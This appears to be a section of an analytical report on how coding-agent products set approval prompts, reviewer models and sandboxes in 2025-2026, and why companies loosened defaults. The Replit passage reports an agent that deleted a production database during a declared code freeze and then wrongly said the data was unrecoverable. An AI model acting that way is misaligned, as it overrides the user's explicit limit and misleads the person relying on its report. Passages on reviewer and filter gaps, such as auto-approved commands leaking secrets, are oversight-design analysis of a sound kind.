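The coding agent pi deliberately leaves out permission pop-ups, according to its documentation as described in KDnuggets' *Working with Pi Coding Agents*. Mario Zechner built pi after months of using Claude Code, which had suited him better when it was more basic. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), he says he prefers "simple, predictable tools". Pi has four tools: read, write, edit and bash, which runs shell commands.

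Zechner's main argument is that the protections in other coding agents are "mostly security theater", because once an agent can write and run code, "it's pretty much game over". According to *Pi Coding Agent*, he also argues that permission dialogs achieve little if a model can read files and use the network, so users should run the agent in a container.

The argument is strong against prompts that show only a command and not the code it will run. It is weaker for accidents, because a person reading the prompt can still notice that a delete command names the wrong folder. It also doesn't apply to a sandbox, which limits the code whatever the command looks like. In a Hacker News thread about the post, the commenter valleyer cited Codex as an exception. Codex's default sandbox provides some of the isolation Zechner recommends without requiring the user to build a container.

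Pi leaves sandboxing and permission controls to the user. As of version 0.84.2, released on 14 August 2026, it still had no built-in sandbox or permission system, according to *Pi Coding Agent Review*. Users who don't run Pi in a container therefore have neither protection. Version 1.0 later added a check that determines whether a project is trusted before Pi loads the project's settings.

### A launcher can override an agent's own default

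Until Superset's April change, its built-in presets started Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot's terminal agent with flags that bypassed approvals, so someone who opened Claude Code through one didn't get the prompts that Anthropic had chosen as the default.

The change replaced the flags so that Claude Code and Gemini CLI started in modes that accept edits but ask about shell commands, and Codex started in its workspace sandbox. For Copilot, saddlepaddle first proposed `--allow-all-tools`. Automated code review found that this still approved shell commands, and the final version allowed only file writes. The old preset for Cursor's terminal agent included a `--yolo` flag, which had never had any effect because Cursor's program doesn't have one.

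Superset also removed OpenCode, pi and mastracode from the presets that new users see, though anyone could add them back. saddlepaddle left existing users' saved commands alone, including the dangerous ones. This avoided breaking anyone's setup, but people already running agents without approvals kept doing so. Microsoft had done the opposite in September 2025, when it renamed VS Code's setting for approving everything and discarded users' old choices.

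### Mistral Vibe loosened edits and tightened scripts

Mistral, a French AI company, launched its terminal agent Vibe on 9 December 2025. Vibe calls its approval modes "agents", and in June 2026 its standard agent still required approval for tool calls, according to Mistral. Mistral later made `accept-edits` the default. Mistral's *Vibe Code* says that Vibe now applies file edits without asking but still requests approval for shell commands.

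This was a modest change to the starting mode. Cursor and Copilot had never asked for approval before ordinary edits. Vibe still asks before the agent opens a `.env` file or reaches outside the project folder, and OpenCode's version 1 had also restricted both.

Mistral had tightened a different default in late May, when Vibe 2.11.1 stopped automatically approving tool calls in runs started by a script, according to NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.11.1*. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, Vibe denies any call that needs approval. Developers can restore the old behaviour with `--auto-approve`, which was also given the shorter name `--yolo` in version 2.17.0 the following month. The release notes don't include a reason for the stricter default. Once `accept-edits` became the default for scripts as well, scripts could edit files unattended but still couldn't run most commands.

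Mistral also added a reviewer model, called smart approve. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes how it handles a call that would otherwise need approval:

1. Vibe applies the user's own rules.
2. It reuses any approval the user has already given for the same call in that session.
3. A model judges the call from the user's request and the call's inputs, and Vibe runs it if the model considers it safe.
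4. If the model considers it risky, Vibe sends the reason back to the agent, which can try something safer. The user sees a prompt if the agent keeps making risky calls, repeats the same one, or the model can't reach a verdict.

A call flagged as risky never runs without the user's confirmation. Like Cursor's and Anthropic's reviewers, Mistral's sends objections back to the agent first, whereas Microsoft's design prompts the user straight away.

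Vibe's protection depended partly on a simpler, faster check that could approve a command before the model reviewed it. That check had been approving `git diff` and similar commands, which can print a password saved in the project. It had also missed sensitive folders when a command first moved into them, as in `cd ~/.ssh && ls`. According to NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.25.1* (2026), version 2.25.1, released on 9 September, fixed both problems. The same release notes list a bug that made the reviewer fail for some users of other companies' models, so Vibe asked them to approve every call, which was inconvenient but safe.

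Smart approve is optional, and Mistral is rolling it out gradually. Mistral warns that it is "a classifier, not a sandbox", so a command that the model wrongly approves runs with the same access as the user.

### Snowflake's reviewer is optional too

Snowflake, a data-storage company, makes a coding agent called CoCo that also queries customers' databases. In its recommended mode, Default Approvals, CoCo asks the user before running terminal commands or database queries. It makes most file edits without asking, but Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists exceptions. One is `package.json`, which lists a project's dependencies, so the agent can't add an unknown library to that file without approval.

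Auto mode in CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, is still a preview. It approves file reads, workspace edits and read-only queries, and sends everything else to a reviewer model. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, CoCo shows the ordinary prompt. Snowflake says Auto is "currently" opt-in, so the default could change later, but it hasn't so far.

Auto is looser about automations than Bypass Approvals, the mode that turns off nearly every prompt. In Bypass Approvals, CoCo always asks before it creates, changes or runs an automation, because an automation keeps working after the chat ends. In Auto, the reviewer can approve these actions without asking the user. Snowflake also applies the chosen mode to every chat and project on the machine, so a mode chosen for one harmless task stays on for the next.

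Snowflake recommends Default Approvals for overnight automations, even though a prompt will stall the job. It considers a stalled job safer than a runaway agent. Anthropic cited the same kind of stall as a reason to build auto mode.

### Zed and Aider kept the question

The code editor Zed used to have a single setting that automatically approved all of its agent's actions, and it was off by default. Version 0.224.0 replaced it with separate rules for each tool, which Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes. Users can allow actions that match a pattern, deny them, or always require confirmation. If no rule matches, Zed still prompts the user by default, so the release added ways to avoid prompts without changing anything for users who had kept the default settings.

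Zed's patterns can also be too broad. One of its own examples approves any command beginning with `npm install`. But Zed blocks a few commands regardless of what the user has allowed, such as a forced deletion of the home folder or the current project folder.

Zed also began opening new projects in Restricted Mode, in response to vulnerabilities reported by security researchers at Mindgard. In this mode, Zed ignores the settings that came with a project until the user trusts it, which stops a downloaded project from changing the editor's behaviour before then. Restricted Mode doesn't add a prompt for each action.

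Aider, an older open-source terminal agent, has a `--yes-always` flag that automatically answers its questions. According to OpenOxide's analysis of the source code, shell commands still need an explicit yes when the flag is on. Few other agents exclude such a common action from a setting meant to approve everything.

### What Replit changed after its agent deleted a database

The best-known accident of this period happened at Replit, which hosts its users' projects and the agent that works on them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's agent had deleted his production database, the live copy with real records. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him the data couldn't be restored.

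Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that agents would no longer work on a project's live data. It also promised a planning and chat mode in which the agent couldn't change the code.

After the accident, Replit tightened a default by separating databases rather than adding an approval prompt. This suited the failure, because Lemkin had already stated the limit clearly and the agent crossed it anyway. A separate database protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction or the user approves a command without reading it. The planning mode lets the software enforce "don't change anything" instead of relying on the model to comply.

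Replit and Zed connected a stricter default to a specific event, while Superset and Mistral tightened theirs without mentioning one. Accidents and vulnerability reports can therefore lead a company to tighten its defaults, but a stricter default alone isn't evidence that something went wrong.

### Which of these defaults came first

The table shows how five of these agents handled the four test actions in late 2026 for a user who had written no rules and turned on no optional sandbox.

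| Agent and starting mode | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Install a package | Push to a remote repository | Change in starting mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, version 2 | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | Fewer checks than in version 1 |
| Pi | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | None for tool calls |
| Mistral Vibe, `accept-edits` | No prompt for most files | Asks | Asks | Asks | Stopped asking about most edits after June 2026 |
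| Snowflake CoCo, Default Approvals | No prompt for most files | Asks | Asks | Asks | No move to Auto |
| Zed | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | None |

Pi had a permissive default by November 2025, and OpenCode had one by April 2026 at the latest. Cursor made a reviewer model its default in May 2026 and Anthropic did so in August, so neither project could have been copying those changes. Neither adopted a reviewer afterwards. Codex's Auto and Cursor's sandbox came out before Zechner's post, but both kept operating-system limits that pi doesn't have.

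Mistral and Snowflake built reviewers like those of their larger rivals but left them optional. Zed focused on improving its rules. All three still asked about shell commands by default, even though the large products had moved away from prompts.

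## The companies' reasons weighed against the timing of rivals' releases

Between 9 March and 14 August 2026, four companies made six releases that let coding agents work with fewer approval prompts. Only two of the releases, Cursor's in May and Anthropic's in August, changed how a new session starts. The other four added an option or made one easier to reach.

The table lists these releases and the main changes before and after them in date order. The last column gives the number of days since the previous row.

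| Date | Release | What it changed | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Codex recommends Auto for folders under version control | Recommended mode | |
| End of October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 runs commands in a sandbox on macOS | Default handling of commands, on some plans | |
| 18 November 2025 | Antigravity launches and recommends agent-assisted development | Recommended mode of a new product | |
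| 9 March 2026 | VS Code adds a permissions picker | Choice only | |
| 24 March | Claude Code previews auto mode | Choice only | 15 |
| 23 April | Codex adds Auto-review | Choice only | 30 |
| 29 May | Cursor makes Auto-review its recommended default | Starting mode, for new users | 36 |
| 10 June | VS Code 1.124 makes Autopilot available to everyone | Choice only | 12 |
| 14 August | Claude Code starts in auto mode on Pro, Max and Team | Starting mode | 65 |
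| 28 September | Claude Code extends this to every plan and provider | Starting mode | 45 |
| 12 October | Antigravity previews Auto | Choice only | 14 |
| 26 October | VS Code's Assisted permissions leave preview | Choice only | 14 |

The calendar leaves out moves in the other direction, such as Google's stricter recommendation for Antigravity by May.

### How much a short gap can show

Microsoft can't have built Autopilot in response to Cursor's new default, even though VS Code 1.124 came out only 12 days after that change. doview (2026), which summarises VS Code's public test builds, lists Autopilot in a build from 5 March. In June, Microsoft only switched on a feature that already existed.

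That difference limits what can be inferred from release dates. A reviewer model takes a long time to build and test, so a gap of a few days rules out copying. Changing which existing modes people can select, or which one a session starts in, may take only a few lines of code. A company could make that change within days of a rival's announcement or could have planned it for months, and the release date doesn't show which happened.

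Frequent releases also make coincidences likely, because almost anything one company does falls within days of something a rival did. VS Code moved to weekly releases in March and went from version 1.111 to 1.115 in about a month, according to GitHub (2026). Claude Code went from version 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 in one week, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

The six releases from March to August are not bunched together either. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other four fell at random in the 158 days between them, the shortest gap would average about 6 days and the longest about 72. The actual gaps are 12 and 65 days. Six dates are too few to rule out that one company reacted to another, but their spacing gives no reason to think so.

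It is harder to attribute to chance that all five releases came in the same year. At the start of 2026, none of the five large companies had announced a separate reviewer model for its coding agent, and by the end of October all five offered one.

### The reasons the companies gave

The companies gave four main reasons for reducing prompts.

| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Users approve prompts by habit | Cursor (February 2026), Anthropic (March and August), OpenAI (April) |
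| Prompts push users towards bypass modes or rules that are too broad | Cursor (October 2025, on broad rules), Anthropic (March), OpenAI (April) |
| Agents should be able to work longer unattended | Microsoft and GitHub (March), Anthropic (March and August), OpenAI (April) |
| Fewer interruptions mean more output | OpenAI (April), GitHub (July), Anthropic (August) |

The first two reasons concern safety, and Microsoft and GitHub didn't give them for the spring and summer releases. GitHub said in March that VS Code had become practical for "longer-running and more complex tasks", and in July GitHub (2026) said the latest changes helped developers "move faster while staying in control". GitHub didn't claim in either statement that fewer prompts make people safer.

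OpenAI gave all four reasons, but its launch post (OpenAI, 2026) didn't argue that prompts themselves create risk. Trębacz and colleagues made that argument a week later. In March, Anthropic gave every reason except output, which it added in August.

A company's stated reasons don't predict what it did with its default. OpenAI made the fullest argument of the four companies but did not change its default. No company gave competition as a reason, but few companies would, so the omission is only weak evidence that competition didn't matter.

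### An outside check on careless approval

The claim that people approve prompts without looking comes from companies that wanted to remove the prompts. Wu and colleagues had no product to defend, so their November 2026 survey is a useful check. It partly supports the claim, since nearly two-thirds of the 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did,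 for six of the seven types of action.

A less worrying explanation is that developers who click through prompts may have moved their attention to the work itself. About 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite a February 2026 Anthropic study which found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often.

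Several limits make the survey weaker support for the companies than its headline figure suggests:

- Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be sensible, as Wu and colleagues point out.
- The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, most of them in the United States.
- Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allowlists, which determine what people still have to approve.
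- They recruited people in August and September 2026 and asked about the past month. About 79% used Claude Code, whose starting mode changed on 14 August, so the survey can't show what habits were like beforehand.

Even if approvals are often careless, there are remedies besides a reviewer model. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 coded answers cited more reliable agents, and 59% cited limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. In response to a separate question, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

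Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. VS Code's Assisted permissions come closest to this approach among the companies' reviewers.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If the companies acted mainly on their own safety evidence, we would expect them to have had results before they changed a default, and those with the best results to have changed the most.

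If the companies were instead responding to pressure from rivals, they would start work on a feature after a competitor released one, and when one company changed its default approval setting, others would soon make similar changes. They would probably also compare themselves with each other in public.

The changes could instead have a shared cause, such as models that can work for hours. An agent that works for two minutes may ask only one or two questions, but an agent left running overnight can stall at its first question. In that case, several companies would start building similar settings at about the same time, without seeing each other's work, and release them alongside models or features meant for long tasks.

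All three explanations can be true at once, and the companies may have had different motives, so it is useful to ask which changes each explanation can account for.

### Codex had a reviewer before Anthropic announced one

OpenAI develops Codex's terminal version in public, so outsiders can date its work. A code change titled *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* let users send approval requests to a second agent, then called the guardian. Vaughan reports in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* that OpenAI added the change to Codex's main code on 13 March. That was 11 days before Anthropic announced auto mode.

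OpenAI had started even earlier. The change affected 106 files, added about 5,500 lines and included a way to carry over `guardian_approval`, an older setting that OpenAI was already phasing out. People were also trying the feature before Anthropic's announcement. Vaughan mentions a bug report, closed on 23 March, about a guardian review that finished without a verdict.

OpenAI didn't get the idea from Anthropic's launch, because it had already merged its own code by then. Anthropic almost certainly didn't copy that code either. It published its reviewer's error rates the day after its launch, and it would have been hard to build and test a reviewer in the 12 days since OpenAI's merge. In July 2025, before either company, Microsoft had publicly proposed using a model to judge commands. This timing is the strongest evidence for a shared cause.

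The code history can't show whether OpenAI hurried Auto-review because of Anthropic's launch or simply released it when it was finished. OpenAI merged four changes to the guardian on 10 and 11 April, when it was still experimental and off by default. One stopped Codex from resending the whole conversation to the reviewer each time, which saved time and money in long sessions. Auto-review launched on 23 April, 41 days after OpenAI first merged the guardian.

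In Cursor's case, the dates don't rule out a response to rivals. When Cursor released Auto-review, OpenAI's code had been public for 77 days and Anthropic's detailed description of its own reviewer for 65. Cursor's design is closer to OpenAI's, since both rely on a sandbox first. But Cursor's sandbox was already seven months old, so adding a reviewer for the remaining commands was an obvious next step. No public code history shows when Cursor began work on the reviewer.

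### Whether the evidence came first

Only one of the main changes followed published safety evidence.

| Change | When the company published figures |
|---|---|
| Cursor's sandbox default, end of October 2025 | Nearly four months later, on interruptions only |
| VS Code's permissions picker, 9 March 2026 | None with the release |
| Claude Code's auto mode preview, 24 March | 1 day later |
| Codex Auto-review, 23 April | 7 days later |
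| Cursor's Auto-review default, 29 May | Figures on blocks and interruptions, but not on missed dangers |
| VS Code 1.124, 10 June | None with the release |
| Claude Code's new starting mode, 14 August | 7 days earlier |

Companies can have evidence long before they publish it. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that OpenAI wanted clear evaluations before using Auto-review internally, and some of their data came from March. Anthropic made auto mode the default for all its internal use of Claude Code. Claude Code's creator said that the team had long used only auto mode and couldn't imagine going back to manual approval, according to a Chinese news report published five days before the switch (华尔街见闻, *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*). Internal use provides some evidence, but the people who build an agent know its weaknesses better than most customers do.

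The size of each company's change also didn't correspond to how much evidence it published. Cursor changed its default without publishing a miss rate. OpenAI published favourable results but kept its reviewer optional. Only Anthropic published substantial evidence and then changed its starting mode.

Even Anthropic published its evidence in the same announcement as its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether worse results would have stopped the change. Anthropic had also opened auto mode to Max and Pro subscribers, and then to everyone, while its March error rates were the main ones available. Those releases are easier to defend because they only gave people the option of using it.

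### New models and longer tasks

Anthropic's releases fit the shared-cause explanation well. Auto mode launched only on newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It still doesn't support 4.5-generation models, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Later changes also came with newer models. Max subscribers got auto mode in April with Opus 4.7. In July, a single release made Opus 4.8 the default model for customers using Claude through other companies' clouds and let them select auto mode without opting in. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) called these the two biggest changes for those customers. In August, Anthropic argued that auto mode made it more practical to leave models "like Claude Opus 5" running for hours.

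OpenAI's timing also fits, though the link is to a product rather than a model. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could "take on ongoing and repeatable work". Auto-review followed a week later, and OpenAI recommended it for "long tasks and automations". Trębacz and colleagues wanted agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, but placed this in the "far future", which, according to a footnote, might mean "as soon as late-2026".

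Agents were also becoming much more common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, in which 31% of developers used agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. More people were therefore seeing approval prompts, whichever product they used.

Capable models and customers with long tasks explain why so many companies built reviewers in 2026. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had both and kept their reviewers optional, so these shared conditions don't explain which companies made reviewers the default. They also don't explain the sandboxes of 2025, which removed many approval prompts before any of these reviewers existed.

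### Why individual plans changed first

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers 45 days after it did so for individual and Team customers. By then, the wider default had reached users. On 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic said administrators needed time to review the change. This is believable, because companies may have rules about who can approve changes to their systems. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that auto mode is safer, since the delay left many business users in the mode Anthropic considered riskier.

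Competition would produce the same order, because a single developer can switch to another agent in an afternoon, while a large company may have a contract and a long approval process. Billing could also explain the order. Anthropic immediately stopped charging its own subscribers for the reviewer, but it had to work with its cloud partners before doing the same for their customers.

In March, by contrast, Anthropic released auto mode first to Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it. If the company had mainly wanted to stop individual developers from leaving, it would probably have started with individual subscribers.

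Other companies were cautious with business customers too. Cursor left Team and Enterprise plans out of its sandbox default in October 2025, and Google doesn't offer Antigravity's Auto setting to business accounts. The order in which different customers got these settings could have many reasons, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

### Signs of rivalry

Anthropic's comparison with Codex in its August announcement is the clearest sign of competition. Anthropic did not need to test a competitor's product to decide whether auto mode was safer than manual approval, but the comparison helps customers choose between the two companies. Anthropic also noted OpenAI's latest update to Auto-review, so it was following its rival's releases closely.

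Both companies made automated review free for some users. A reviewer model uses extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, every time it checks an action. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for these checks in Claude Code. OpenAI took a similar step in October. Auto-review's checks are now free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account and don't count towards usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

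Both companies had good reasons to make the reviewer free, even though it looks like one was matching the other's offer. Anthropic was about to turn the reviewer on for people who hadn't asked for it, and charging them would have caused complaints. OpenAI's customers were already asking about the cost. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer found that Auto-review took far more turns than the models the team had chosen, on a dashboard showing 12,092 turns in a month. The customer asked whether this counted against paid usage and how to turn it off. One reply suggested going back to manual approval or loosening the rules. Charging for a safety check gives people a reason to disable it, so a company concerned only with safety might also make it free.

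Users sometimes named competitors. The February bug report about Antigravity's unwanted prompts, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, listed a "competitive disadvantage vs. Cursor" as one effect of the problem. But that user was complaining about a broken setting, not asking for a looser default. Google's recommendation had become stricter by May, so it shows no sign of competitive pressure.

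Executives were more open about competing on price. In May, Anthropic moved the use of outside agent tools on its paid plans to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that some people replying to Noah Zweben, a Claude Code product manager, claimed to be switching to Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

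Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan the following week. It had been widening access since March, and nothing in the announcement connects the extension to the loss of those customers.

When executives talked about approvals, they didn't mention rivals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that Auto-review reduced human approvals "to only when they're really needed" (gdb, 2026). The remark by Claude Code's creator was about how Anthropic's own team worked.

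Rivalry clearly affected how the companies priced and advertised their reviewers, but there is much less sign that it decided which mode a new session started in. A race over defaults should have been most visible after 14 August, when Anthropic's change gave its rivals something to match. OpenAI could have responded quickly, since it already had a reviewer, favourable test results and, from October, free checks. Yet on 18 November its release notes still showed no change to the default reviewer. Microsoft and Google released their own reviewers in October but left them optional.
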